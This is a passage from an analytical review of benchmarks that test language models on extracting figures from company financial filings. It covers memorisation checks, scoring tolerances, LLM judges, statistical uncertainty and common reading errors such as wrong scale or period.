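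In an earlier study, *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They gave GPT-4 balance sheets and income statements without company names, replaced years with labels such as *t* and *t* − 1, and put every company's items in the same format. They report that GPT-4 could not make informed guesses about the company or the year, and that it predicted the direction of 2023 profits about as well as in earlier years, although 2023 was after its training cutoff. The result deserves some caution because they withdrew the preprint in February 2025, according to the reference list in *EDINET-Bench*.

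The kind of document probably explains most of the disagreement. Text describes products, customers and events, while a standardised table contains little except numbers. Apple is also easier to recognise than a typical Japanese manufacturer, and the models in Ye's test are newer. Hiding names may therefore work for bare tables from little-known companies, but a test made of such tables would not measure whether a model can read a real filing.

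Some researchers hide only the company's name. Wu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *CAME*, a study of revenue forecasts for 12 large technology companies, that a model can still identify a company from its remaining financial details. Testers who hide names can check whether this worked by asking the model to guess the company. A correct guess shows that hiding the name failed, but a wrong guess is weaker evidence that it worked, because the model might recognise the company from a different passage or recall a figure without naming its source.

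Hiding names can also make the task harder. In another experiment with films, Yang and colleagues gave models tables in which a range of years had replaced the release year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro restored the right year for 91% of films with real titles but only 18% of films with invented ones. The ranges were the same in both tables, and choosing the middle year would have been right 88% of the time. Most of the fall must therefore come from the change of titles, but the invented titles may have made the task harder as well as preventing the model from recalling the year. If a model's score drops after a tester hides company names, the drop could likewise come from either effect or both.

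### Quotations and closed-book runs

Requiring a quotation makes it harder for a model to earn a mark from memory alone. If the model has to copy the row label, the number and the column heading, software can check whether they appear on the page. A model that never found Harrow's income statement might have memorised $1,284 million, but it would have to guess the row label.

The check is less useful when the model finds the page, because it can recall the figure, then look for a matching row and quote it perfectly. Ye shows that citations can look proper even when outside knowledge has affected an answer. In one experiment, DeepSeek had to predict which of two companies would grow faster, using only filings available at the time. Ye then put one company's future revenue in the instructions, which the model could not cite. Compared with runs that supplied the other company's figure, the final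 choice moved towards the company whose revenue was given in 17 of 48 tasks and away from it in four. The model had the same documents available to cite in both sets of runs.

Running the same questions closed-book is the easiest way to find out how much of a test a model can answer from memory. It needs no extra documents or answers, and it lets the tester split the open-book results by whether the model also answered correctly without the reports. Suppose a model answers 300 of 1,000 questions correctly from memory, and its open-book results are as follows.

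| | Questions | Correct with the filing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly from memory | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| Not answered correctly from memory | 700 | 595 | 85% |
| All | 1,000 | 880 | 88% |

The 85% is a better estimate than the 88% of how well the model reads figures it has not memorised, but it is still imperfect. The 300 remembered questions probably include many about total revenue at large companies, which may be easier to read as well as to remember. The ten-point gap therefore reflects both memorisation and how hard the figures are to read.

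Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a closed-book test gives only a lower limit on what the model has memorised, because a different wording or an additional clue might bring out a figure that the first question did not. In an open-book test, the filing supplies many such clues. Asking in several wordings helps to show how stable the result is. When Ye increased the number of wordings for Qwen from two to five, average recall fell only from 49% to 47%, which suggests that two wordings are enough for a rough estimate of it.

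Another check is to remove the page with the answer and leave the rest of the filing, as in Nandula's questions whose correct response is "not found". If the remaining pages do not contain or imply Harrow's revenue and the model still answers $1,284 million, the figure came from its memory. This is closer to an open-book test than asking with no document, but it can miss memorisation, because a model that follows instructions may recall the figure and still correctly reply "not found".

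A closed-book run and a sample of altered pages work well together in a test that uses existing filings. The closed-book run measures how many questions the model answers correctly without the document, and the altered pages measure how often it answers from memory instead of from the document. New filings are still preferable for the main score.

### Two tests that found little sign of memorisation

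Spörer and Sugiura et al. both looked for contamination in tests built on annual reports and found little sign of it, but their checks rule out only some of the ways it could occur.

Spörer's most informative check tests whether accuracy depended on what the search system retrieved. Across twenty models, accuracy was 77.9% on questions for which the system retrieved enough information and 12.0% on the 575 for which it did not. Retrieval would have made much less difference if the models had memorised the reference answers, so this gap is good evidence against widespread exposure to the questions and answers.

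The 12.0% result is weaker evidence about the figures. Some reference answers list several items, such as profit, earnings per share and cash flow, so a model that remembered only one of them would still be wrong. The task also required answers based solely on the report, which discourages a model from using its memory. But some of the 12.0% must come from partial information in the retrieved passages. The number is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the models remembered.

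If memory did turn 12% of reading failures into correct answers, the formula above implies that it added about three points to the score of 77.9%. The four models that Spörer tested last were 20–29% accurate without sufficient passages. At 29%, memory would account for about nine points of the same score. Spörer thinks these models were probably better at using partial information, but he notes that they also had the latest training cutoffs and were graded by a different version of the LLM judge, so he cannot separate the causes.

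In his second check, Spörer found that the models ranked in broadly the same order on American and other reports, so it is unlikely that one model had an unusual advantage from memorising one country's filings. This check would not reveal memorisation that raised every model's score by a similar amount. All the models did slightly better on American reports. Spörer attributes this to easier documents, but American companies also receive more coverage in English, so memorisation could have contributed.

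Accuracy did not fall for later years either. It was 76.8% for reports from 2021, 77.4% for 2022 and 81.0% for 2023. A fall would be expected if the models had seen the older reports but not the newer ones. But nearly all of the twenty models came out in 2025 or 2026, so reports from all three years were probably public before their training ended. With no clearly unseen year, accuracy would be expected to stay stable with or without memorisation.

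Spörer also argues that memorisation is implausible because his reports contain about 83 million tokens, roughly 0.001% of the text used to train a leading model. This argument is unconvincing for well-known figures such as a company's revenue, which may appear in thousands of articles and databases besides the report. DeepSeek's 84% recall in Ye's audit shows that a model can learn such figures even though each company's filings are a tiny part of its training data. The argument is stronger for obscure numbers that appear only in the report.

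Sugiura and colleagues tested whether models could detect accounting fraud and found no decline in performance for recent reports. This has little bearing on whether models remember figures, because they only had to judge whether each report was fraudulent. The best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored only 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, so it had evidently not memorised most of the answers. The test also included only 224 reports over about ten years, or some 20 a year, so chance could hide even a large decline.

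In their other check, models could rarely name a company from its tables. But a model may fail to recognise Harrow from the number 1,284 and still recall that number when a question names the company, as most reading tests do.

Spörer writes that his analysis cannot rule out leakage, and Sugiura and colleagues say that a fully uncontaminated test would need reports from after the model's cutoff. A more direct check is already possible with Financial Touchstone, which asks for total revenue in each of its 495 reports. Putting those questions to the same twenty models without any passages would show how many of the answers they have memorised.

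## Scoring numerical answers and estimating uncertainty

The tester has to decide whether each reply matches the answer key, and the rule used can change the score substantially. One chatbot's replies to the same 500 questions scored 64% under one rule and 85% under another.

### From a reply to a number

Suppose a tester asks for Harrow's 2025 revenue and the model replies, "Revenue rose from $1,190 million in 2024 to $1.284 billion in 2025." Scoring takes four steps:

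1. Extract the number that answers the question, here 1.284. If the reply gives no answer, record a refusal and stop.
2. Convert the unit and scale to those of the answer key, which gives 1,284 million dollars.
3. Settle the sign, here positive.
4. Compare the result with the key.

The first step, extracting the number from the reply, is easy when replies are short. Shah and colleagues extracted revenue figures with fixed text patterns and checked 100 replies by hand. The patterns found the number in all 85 replies that contained one and found nothing in the other 15.

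Longer replies are harder to score. In Daloopa's *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval*, one question for the chatbots was about the 2022 adjusted EBITDA of YDUQS, a Brazilian education company. Claude replied with the ordinary EBITDA and two quarterly figures, and said it could not find the figure requested. Software that took the first amount as the answer would have recorded a wrong answer instead of no answer. Requiring a fixed format, with one field for the number and one for the unit, avoids most of these errors. A reply that offers two candidates should count as wrong, because otherwise a model could earn marks by listing the figure from every column.

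Scoring also needs a rule for plus and minus signs. Kim and Huang asked for Smith & Wesson's loss from discontinued operations in one quarter, and their answer key gives −$53 thousand. "A loss of $53 thousand" is also correct, so their scoring instructions accept brackets or words such as "loss" in place of a minus sign. Nandula did not score signs, because filings display negative values inconsistently. His rule is simple, but it can give credit to a model that reports a loss as a profit. For items that can be either, the question should ask the model to state whether the figure is a profit or a loss.

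### Relative error and tolerance

After conversion, an exact-match rule accepts only the value in the key. A tolerance also accepts answers whose relative error is small enough:

$$\text{relative error}=\frac{|\text{answer}-\text{key}|}{|\text{key}|}$$

For Harrow's revenue of $1,284 million, the choice of tolerance affects two of these five answers.

| Answer | Relative error | Exact match | 1% | 5% | 10% |
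|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.284 billion | 0% | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| $1,284 thousand | 99.9% | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| −$1,284 million | 200% | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| $1,310 million | 2.0% | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| $1,190 million | 7.3% | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

A 10% tolerance accepts the last answer, which is Harrow's revenue for 2024. It also accepts the previous year's revenue for any company whose revenue grew by up to 11.1% or fell by up to 9.1% during the year, which must include many established businesses. With a 5% tolerance, the limits are growth of 5.3% and a fall of 4.8%.

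Exact-match scoring can be too strict. One question in Daloopa's test asked for the quarterly revenue of Hero MotoCorp, an Indian motorcycle maker. The correct answer was ₹9,827.05 crore. Three chatbots answered ₹9,827 crore, and Daloopa marked them wrong for an error of 0.0005%. Another system gave the figure for a different quarter, ₹8,538.85 crore, which is 13.1% too low. A 20% tolerance would also have accepted that answer.

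A rule based on rounding handles both cases better than any percentage. The tester rounds the key to the precision of the answer and requires a match, with a minimum of, say, three significant figures. For Harrow, "$1.28 billion" then passes, but "$1.3 billion" fails because it has only two significant figures. $1,290 million also fails because it is not a correct rounding of 1,284, though a 1% tolerance would accept it. Wider tolerances make more sense in closed-book tests, where an approximate memory may be worth measuring. Even there, publishing results at several tolerances is worthwhile. Shah and colleagues repeated their analysis at 5%, 10% and 20%, and their finding that GPT-4o is more accurate about larger companies hardly changed.

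Relative error breaks down for small keys. If the key is zero, the formula divides by zero. If Harrow reports other income of $1 million and the model answers $2 million, the relative error is 100%, although the two figures differ by a single unit of rounding. The usual remedy is to add a fixed allowance *h* to the percentage tolerance *t* and apply whichever is larger:

$$|\text{answer}-\text{key}|\le\max(t\,|\text{key}|,\;h)$$

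A sensible *h* is half the last printed unit, which is $0.5 million for Harrow. With *t* at 1%, the rule allows a difference of $12.84 million on revenue and $0.5 million on other income. If the key is zero, the rule accepts only answers that round to zero. A percentage, such as a growth rate of 7.9%, is better scored to within 0.1 percentage points than to within 5% of its value.

Average relative error is a poor summary. A figure that is a thousand times too large has an error of 99,900%, so one such answer among 100 raises the average to 999% even if the other 99 are perfect. The median error, or the share of answers within a tolerance, is more informative.

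### Daloopa's 500 questions

Daloopa put 500 questions, each with a single number as its answer, to five chatbots through their ordinary web apps. It also tested Claude with a connection to Daloopa's own database. The report is undated, but the test took place between August 2025 and January 2026. The test included GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Daloopa's *The promise and the gap* describes Kim and Huang's study of January 2026 as an extension of the earlier work. All the models are now several generations old.

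| System | Exact match | Within 10% | Within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 with Daloopa's tool | 91.6% | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5 Thinking) | 64.2% | 85.2% | 89.5% |
| Grok 4 | 57.2% | 80.1% | 84.7% |
| Perplexity Finance | 34.2% | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.4% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.8% | 44.5% | 58% |

ChatGPT scored 81.8% when answers could be off by up to 5%. Daloopa has published another version of the report with slightly different figures, including 63.8% and 83.1% for ChatGPT and 94.2% for Daloopa's own tool.

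Daloopa sells the tool that ranked first. *Daloopa*, Anthropic's listing for the tool among Claude's connectors, calls it a "zero-hallucination foundation" for financial analysis. More important for the comparison, the answer key and the tool seem to draw on the same database. For YDUQS, the expected answer and the tool's answer link to the same record number. The 91.6% score is good evidence that Claude can look up a figure in Daloopa's database, but the 27-point lead over ChatGPT partly reflects the source of the answer key.

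Differences in how fiscal years are labelled can affect whether an answer is marked correct. Asked for the overseas building backlog of Hazama Ando, a Japanese builder, at the end of fiscal 2022, Grok gave ¥14,569 million and said it was for the year to March 2023. Daloopa's answer key has ¥10,969 million, and Daloopa marked Grok wrong for using fiscal 2023. But Daloopa itself labels the year to March 2023 as fiscal 2022, so Grok's answer was at least defensible if its figure was right for the dates it gave. On the 170 companies whose fiscal year differs from the calendar year, the tool scored 88.2% and ChatGPT 42.4%, and some of that gap may come from the labels.

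Daloopa attributes about half of all errors across the six systems (763 of 1,548) to ambiguous questions, but 351 of the 763 came from Gemini. ChatGPT's largest class of errors was rounding and formatting, with 76 errors against 62 for ambiguity. The ambiguous class also includes answers that no reading of the question explains. For example, Gemini gave the gross profit of NCR Voyix's retail hardware business as $45 million instead of $9 million, and Daloopa classed the error as "ambiguous question handling". The share of questions that really were ambiguous is probably well below half.

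The tolerance results have a different flaw. They must leave out at least some refusals that the exact-match figures count as wrong. Claude without the tool declined to answer 159 of the 500 questions, so it cannot have been right on more than 341, but a score of 86.3% on all 500 would require about 431 correct answers. If the tolerance figures leave out all refusals, the change of denominator accounts for about 15 of the 36 points that Claude appears to gain at a 1% tolerance (from 31.4% to 67.5%). ChatGPT is much less affected because it had at most 17 refusals. Its 81.8% would still be at least 79% if all 500 questions were counted.

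### Fixed rules and LLM judges

Scoring with fixed rules gives the same result every time, costs almost nothing and lets anybody reproduce the score, but it fails on replies in an unexpected form. An LLM judge handles those replies more easily, and answers that list several items or explain something are hard to score without one.

Kim and Huang used GPT-5.2 as their judge and told it that "$1.5 billion", "1,500 million" and "1500000 thousand" are equal. They reviewed 524 answers it had marked wrong and found that 13 were right. Most of the mistakes involved signs, rounding or replies that gave a value in several formats. Rules set in advance can settle all of these cases. Correcting the mistakes added only about 0.3 points to the average score.

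They did not check the answers that the judge marked right. If the judge was mistaken on 2.5% of those, the same error rate as for the answers it rejected, nearly 90 of the roughly 3,500 accepted answers would be wrong, and the average score would be about 2.2 points too high.

Written instructions make a judge more consistent. Spörer set a threshold for each type of question. For key financial figures, an answer had to include at least 60% of the items in the reference answer and all the headline ones, such as revenue and net income. When other judges re-graded 100 answers, they agreed with the original verdicts 89–94% of the time. That is fairly high, but the 6–11% disagreement rate is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models in his ranking. His main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, also ranked first among the models tested, and another Claude model came second. A sample of 100 answers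 is too small to rule out a bias that raised the Claude models' scores by a point or two. Kim and Huang's results could have a similar bias, because their judge, GPT-5.2, was also one of the models they tested.

For single figures, it is best to score with fixed rules and send a judge only the replies that the rules cannot parse. People should then check a sample of both accepted and rejected answers, as with the answer key. They should also check the error labels, because the two judges in the FinReason Cup gave close overall scores but different error breakdowns.

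### Wrong answers, refusals and error classes

Perplexity Finance and Claude without the tool had similar exact-match accuracy in Daloopa's test, but they failed in different ways.

| System | Right | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Finance | 34.2% | 7.0% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.4% | 31.8% | 36.8% |

Someone who relied on Perplexity would have received 110 more wrong figures in 500 questions. Whether that makes it worse depends on what a wrong figure costs. If a right answer is worth 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −*c*, Claude is the better choice whenever

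$$31.4-36.8c>34.2-58.8c$$

which is true for any *c* above about 0.13. A wrong figure in a financial model usually does far more harm than that. Accuracy alone would rank Perplexity first, and the rate of wrong answers alone would reward a model that refused everything. A tester should publish all three rates.

Spörer's results have the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked thirteenth of twenty models in accuracy (76.6%) but had the lowest rate of unsupported claims (0.08%). Mistral 3 ranked fifth in accuracy (81.3%), but 13.0% of its answers contained unsupported claims.

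Rates of right and wrong answers need a common denominator. Shah and colleagues divide the number of wrong figures by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly. By that measure, a model with 90 right answers, 9 wrong ones and 1 refusal has a "hallucination rate" of 90%, although only 9% of its replies were wrong. Nandula calculates accuracy on the 875 questions that have an answer, but the rate of wrong answers on all 1,000. Questions with no answer in the pages supplied need a separate rate.

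A refusal may also result from the service used to access the model rather than from the model's ability. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, refused 20 of Spörer's questions, including six about Nintendo, through its developer's service but answered all 20 through a third-party service. Testers should record which service they used.

Wrong answers are more useful when the tester sorts them by rules written before the results come in. For Harrow's revenue, software could apply these tests in order and stop at the first match:

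1. The answer is the key multiplied or divided by a power of ten (scale error).
2. It is the key with the opposite sign (sign error).
3. It is the same item for another period (wrong period).
4. It is another figure in the filing (wrong item).
5. It matches nothing (unexplained).

Nandula used a shorter list of error types: the right digits at the wrong scale, another figure from the line that contains the answer, and everything else. Such rules are repeatable, but they only identify what a wrong number matches and don't explain why the model gave it. A filing contains well over a thousand figures, so some matches will be accidental. Nandula planned to check 20 classifications per model by hand but did not.

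Broad error classes lose information. Daloopa's "rounding and formatting" class groups the harmless ₹9,827 crore with misplaced decimal points and wrong signs. The tolerance also affects how errors are classified. At a 10% tolerance, Harrow's 2024 revenue counts as correct, so the answer is never checked for a wrong period.

### The margin of error on a single score

A model's score on a sample of questions estimates how it would do on all similar questions. The Wilson interval gives a range for that overall score, and also for the answer key's error rate. In Nandula's test, the most accurate model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 82.7%, with a 95% interval of 80.1% to 85.1%.

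For scores in the middle of the scale, the Wilson interval is close to the usual "plus or minus" margin, but the two differ for rare events. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.08% in Spörer's test seems to correspond to two answers out of 2,392. The "plus or minus" formula gives a range that starts below zero, which is impossible, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.02% to 0.30%. Kimi K2.6 came second with 0.13%, or three answers. When Spörer included the questions for which retrieval had failed, the two models swapped places, and the gap again seems to be a single answer.

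Current rankings are often just as close. On 19 November 2026, the top three models in Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, which covers typical financial analyst tasks, scored 69.47%, 68.56% and 67.85%. Even with 1,000 independent questions, each score would have a margin of error of about 2.9 points.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equally good. If both answered the same questions, the tester can compare them question by question with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. It works equally well for one model in two setups. Nandula ran Granite-4.2-8B, an IBM model, with and without its step-by-step reasoning mode. His published results imply these counts:

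| | Right with reasoning | Wrong with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without reasoning** | 550 | 91 |
| **Wrong without reasoning** | 161 | 73 |

If reasoning made no difference, the 252 questions with different outcomes should split about evenly, like tosses of a fair coin. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 161 to 91 less than once in 50,000 tests.

Nandula made 23 such comparisons. Each has a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this uneven if there is no real difference. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 23 would look significant even if no setup differed from any other. He therefore applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest *p*-value by 23, the next smallest by 22 and so on. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, reasoning did better on 103 questions, and a setup that let the model retry rejected answers did better on 74. The *p*-value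 was about 0.035 before the correction and 0.105 after it, so the apparent advantage of reasoning could be due to chance.

The test can also mislead if one outcome is impossible. When Qwen3.5-9B retried questions, the new answers replaced only those already counted as wrong, so retrying could not lose any questions. It gained 15, which is highly significant although the score rose by only 1.7 points. The result shows that retrying sometimes helps, which the design almost guaranteed.

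### Several questions from one filing

The Wilson interval and the McNemar test both assume that questions are independent, but questions about the same filing are not. If a model misses the caption "in millions" in Harrow's report, it may get every question about that report wrong, and ten wrong answers then provide little more information than one.

The design effect measures how much this matters. If each filing supplies *m* questions and the results within a filing have a correlation of *r*, then

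$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)r,\qquad \text{effective sample}=\frac{\text{number of questions}}{\text{design effect}}$$

Nandula's 1,000 questions cover 90 filings, so *m*, the average number of questions per filing, is about 11.1. If *r*, the correlation between scores on questions from the same filing, is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 10.1 × 0.1 = 2.01, and the 1,000 questions give about as much precision as 500 independent ones. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error grows from 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

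| Correlation *r* | Effective sample | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2.5 points |
| 0.05 | 664 | 3.0 points |
| 0.1 | 497 | 3.5 points |
| 0.2 | 331 | 4.3 points |
| 1 | 90 | 8.3 points |

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. Nandula does not report a correlation, and his intervals treat the questions as independent, but anyone can calculate it from the answers he has published for every model. The true margin may be wider still, because the 90 filings come from 45 companies and a company's annual and quarterly reports look very similar. If the correlation of 0.1 applies to all the questions about a company, the effective sample falls to about 320 and the margin grows to 4.4 points.

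Adding questions from the same filings soon adds little precision. If *r* is 0.1, 90 filings give at most the precision of 90 ÷ 0.1 = 900 independent questions, however many the tester writes. Spörer's design is more efficient because it takes only six questions from each of 495 reports. At the same correlation, his 2,967 questions are equivalent to about 1,980 independent ones.

The tester can account for clustering without estimating *r* by using software to draw 90 filings at random from the 90 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. Applying the same procedure to the difference between two models' scores gives an alternative to the McNemar test that also accounts for clustering.

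This interval leaves out variation between runs. Spörer's entries for DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 both came from a service name that DeepSeek can point to a new version at any time, and he cannot verify which version answered in either run. The two sets of answers differ on 1,527 of the 2,967 questions. If the same version answered both times, those differences came from randomness in its replies. Running each model at least three times, under a dated version name where one exists, would show how much of a small gap between models is due to chance.

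## What errors models make when they read or look up figures

A model given the right filing seldom invents a figure. Most of its wrong answers are real numbers from the filing, but at the wrong scale, for the wrong period or for a similar item. How often the model makes these errors depends on the filing's format, the item and whether it has to find the right page first.

### Plain text, HTML and XBRL compared

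In *Can AI be trusted with financial data?*, Marcelo Farr, William Johnson, Ariel Markelevich and Alexis Montecinos report one of the largest reading tests. They randomly selected 5,000 annual reports filed with the SEC between 2014 and 2023, and asked a language model for 26 items from the primary statements and the notes. They supplied the accounts as plain text, HTML and XBRL, and took the correct answers from commercial databases.

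The error rates below come from Markelevich (2025), a July 2025 summary of the study, and from Lugo's news article *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*, which draws on a March 2026 interview with Markelevich. The last row is all errors minus scale errors.

| | Plain text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |
| Items in the primary statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
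| Items in the notes | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |
| Scale errors | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |
| All errors except scale errors | 10.08% | 9.94% | 9.08% |

Models had half the error rate with XBRL that they had with plain text, and nearly all of the improvement came from making fewer scale errors. XBRL data contain the full amount, so models don't have to notice a caption such as "in millions". Excluding scale errors, the error rates for the three formats are within one percentage point of each other.

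In plain text and HTML, the model's error rate was nearly twice as high for items from the notes, such as current income tax expense, as for items from the primary statements. Judging from the overall error rates, only about a tenth of the answers came from the notes, so this difference may depend on two or three of the 26 items.

Larger companies and those with more segments had higher error rates, whereas in closed-book tests models do better on larger companies.

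Markelevich's summary describes the model only as an "untrained LLM", which presumably means nobody had adapted it to financial data. Lugo reports that the team later repeated the test with "a newer version of Google's Gemini", which made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML. Markelevich took this as a sign that newer models are not always better, but one comparison between two unspecified versions is weak evidence for that, and we can't use it to estimate how today's models would do.

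### How much of the remaining 9% comes from the answer key

Some of the errors that remain with XBRL may occur because the filing and the database disagree. Such disagreements would raise all three error rates by about the same amount, which fits the nearly constant last row of the table.

With XBRL, the model made fewer errors on items from the notes than on items from the primary statements, although the notes were much harder in the other formats. Databases often adjust items in the primary statements, such as cost of goods sold, so errors in the answer key could explain this difference. But a model might also confuse two similar items in any format, and Lugo lists such mix-ups among the errors. Invented figures explain little, since they made up less than 2% of answers when the model had the filing.

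Disagreement with the database could therefore explain anything from none to nearly all of the 9%. It also affects the apparent benefit of XBRL. Suppose 5% of the answer key differed from the filings and the model never matched those wrong entries. Its true error rate would then be 4.4% with XBRL and 13.9% with plain text, so the plain-text rate would be more than three times the XBRL rate instead of twice. Comparing the existing XBRL answers with the tags in the same filings would show how much of the 9% comes from the database, without any new model runs.

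The higher error rates at complex companies call for the same check, because complex accounts probably need more adjustment to fit a database's standard categories.

### Whether XBRL labels make the task easier

The XBRL version of the test is closer to looking up an entry in a list than to reading a report, because the tags give the item, the period and the full amount.

Du and Tang (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, tried to measure how much the labels themselves contribute. In a revision that dates from 2026, they put 432 questions about 100 sampled reports to six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and repeated every question with twelve kinds of input. The questions asked for total assets, net income or one of three ratios. An answer counted as correct only if it also cited evidence for every figure it needed. These are half of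 the results:

| Input | Average words | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| HTML passages from a keyword search | 1,686 | 47.2% |
| HTML passages with table rows kept intact | 1,363 | 58.8% |
| All XBRL facts in the filing | 5,373 | 94.2% |
| Only the facts needed, as text | 14 | 99.5% |
| Only the facts needed, as XBRL | 14 | 99.6% |
| The facts needed, as text, among other facts from the filing | 1,678 | 99.8% |

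When the models were given exactly the facts they needed, XBRL was only 0.1 percentage points better than text. Du and Tang conclude that most of the gap between HTML and XBRL comes from finding the figures and reconstructing the tables. Their conclusion is convincing for the format itself, but a 14-word text contains little more than an item, a period and an amount, so it identifies the figure much as a label would. The 94.2% score with all the XBRL facts suggests that labels are very useful when a model has to pick one figure out of hundreds.

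The experiment is less informative about scale errors. Three of its five question types ask for ratios, and a model that reads both figures in thousands instead of millions still gets the right ratio.

When Du and Tang made the input easier by keeping table rows intact, accuracy improved, but the models also gave more wrong numbers. The share of questions they declined to answer, although the passages contained what they needed, fell from 22.5% to 3.4%, while wrong values and calculations rose from 8.0% to 17.5%.

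Models can also struggle with raw XBRL. *Open FinLLM Leaderboard* (2025) describes attempts to have GPT-4o calculate Coca-Cola's 2023 return on assets from the company's XBRL file. In one, the model wrote code that searched for periods by date, but the file identified them by numbered codes. In another, it read the file but could not identify the right period for net income. Labels also can't make a vague question clear. Fastabend's tool for XBRL International's article gave five answers to one question about revenue.

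Organisations that promote XBRL have publicised the 5,000-report study. XBRL US published Markelevich's summary on its website, and XBRL International's *With AI, structured data wins the day* (2025) presented the results as confirmation of what the XBRL community already knew. Tauriello (2026), a vice president of XBRL US, promoted the organisation's software for connecting language models to its database of filings. This publicity is no reason to doubt the error rates, which four academics measured, but neither organisation's post covers how much the databases might differ from the filings.

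### Wrong answers with genuine quotations

A tester can ask a model to show where it found a number. In his November 2026 test, Filing-Evidence, Nandula required each answer to include a value, its scale, a page number and a quotation, unless the model replied "not found". He ranked ten small open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All ten can run on a single consumer graphics card, so a company could use them without sending its documents elsewhere.

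A program then accepts an answer if it meets four conditions:

1. The answer has the required format.
2. The cited page is one of the three supplied.
3. The quotation appears word for word on that page.
4. The value appears in the quotation.

The program doesn't need an answer key, so it can also check answers in everyday use. Nandula used his key only afterwards, to score the answers. On the 875 questions whose answers were in the supplied pages, the rate at which models gave the right value with acceptable evidence ranged from 17.1% (OLMo-3-7B) to 82.7% (Qwen3.5-9B).

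Across the ten models, 6,237 answers to these questions passed every check, but 944 of them (about 15%) were wrong. That share ranged from 5% for Qwen3.5-9B to 32% for OLMo-3-7B. A genuine quotation from the best of these models is therefore good evidence that the answer is correct, but it is much weaker evidence from the worst.

Of the 944 wrong answers, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from another period or column of the right line, and 13% were the wrong item. The program cannot catch most of these errors. If Harrow's income statement has the line "Revenue 1,284 1,190", a model can quote it exactly and still answer $1,284 thousand (the wrong scale) or $1,190 million (the wrong column). The supplied pages did not state the units for 30 questions, but leaving these out only lowers the share of scale and unit errors from 57% to 54%.

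Qwen3.5-9B was asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months to 30 September 2025. It quoted the right line, which contains four numbers: (1,496), 636, (2,874) and 3,145. They appear to cover the third quarters of 2026 and 2025, then the first nine months of the same two years. Its answer was −2,874 million, but the correct figure is 3,145 million. The answer passed every check because the quotation is real and contains 2,874.

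Nandula suggests also requiring the model to quote the column heading and the statement of units. Software could then check whether both apply to the chosen number, though matching a heading to a column is harder than matching words on a page.

### Why a second attempt did not help

Nandula's program kept every answer that passed the checks. When an answer failed, the program told the model which check it had failed and asked for a new answer. These retries raised accuracy by 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points.

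Wrong answers that the program accepts are never retried, so retrying cannot reduce their number. It can add more, because a model may keep a wrong value and find a line that contains it. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, retried 177 answers, of which 31 became correct and 16 became wrong answers that the program accepted. Across all ten models, retrying added 204 correct answers and 79 accepted wrong ones.

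Step-by-step reasoning reduced the number of accepted wrong answers in all five ranked models that offer it, by between 31% and 56%, although for one of them the change could have been due to chance. It also raised accuracy in every model except Qwen3.5-9B, whose accuracy fell from 82.7% to 74.6%, mainly because it reached the output limit on 180 questions and often gave no usable answer. On the questions it finished, it was slightly more accurate than without reasoning. The models produced 8 to 67 times as much output when reasoning, which could matter to someone extracting thousands of figures.

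### Similar statements from other years

A model can also take a figure from the wrong document. Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports a test that the company Seekr published in November 2026. The test used two models from 2024 and 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements, which look much alike from year to year.

| Statements supplied | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
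|---|---|---|
| Only the right one | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The right one and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Those found by searching the whole collection | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The last row counts only questions the models answered. Most of the overall drop came from searches finding the wrong statement. The right statement was always available in the second row, so the drop of 5 to 10 percentage points there must have another cause. Seekr traced which source had shaped each answer and concluded that the models sometimes used a statement from another year.

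The sample is small. Llama answered eight fewer questions correctly in the second row than in the first, and Qwen answered four fewer. Even if no answers went from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a four-question change about one time in eight, and an eight-question change less than one time in a hundred. The evidence of a real drop is therefore fairly good for Llama, but Qwen's drop could be due to chance.

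The models Du and Tang tested almost never made this mistake. In a separate test with 99 questions, the researchers changed the correct figures and kept the original ones as decoys, for instance by assigning them to the previous year or a single segment. The models were still right 99.5% of the time. These models were newer than Seekr's, and each number came with its own description. A nearby figure from another year may therefore cause less trouble than having to work out which year a number belongs to, as in the Bank of America example.

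### Comparisons between companies and years

Some questions require figures from several documents. *Fin-RATE* (2026) tested 17 models on 7,500 questions about 43 companies, using filings from 2020 to 2025. A third of the questions concern a single passage, a third compare companies, and a third cover changes at one company over time. In the results below, the models received the right passages, so they did not have to search for them.

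| | Single passage | Comparing companies | Across years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models | 28.8% | 10.1% | 14.4% |
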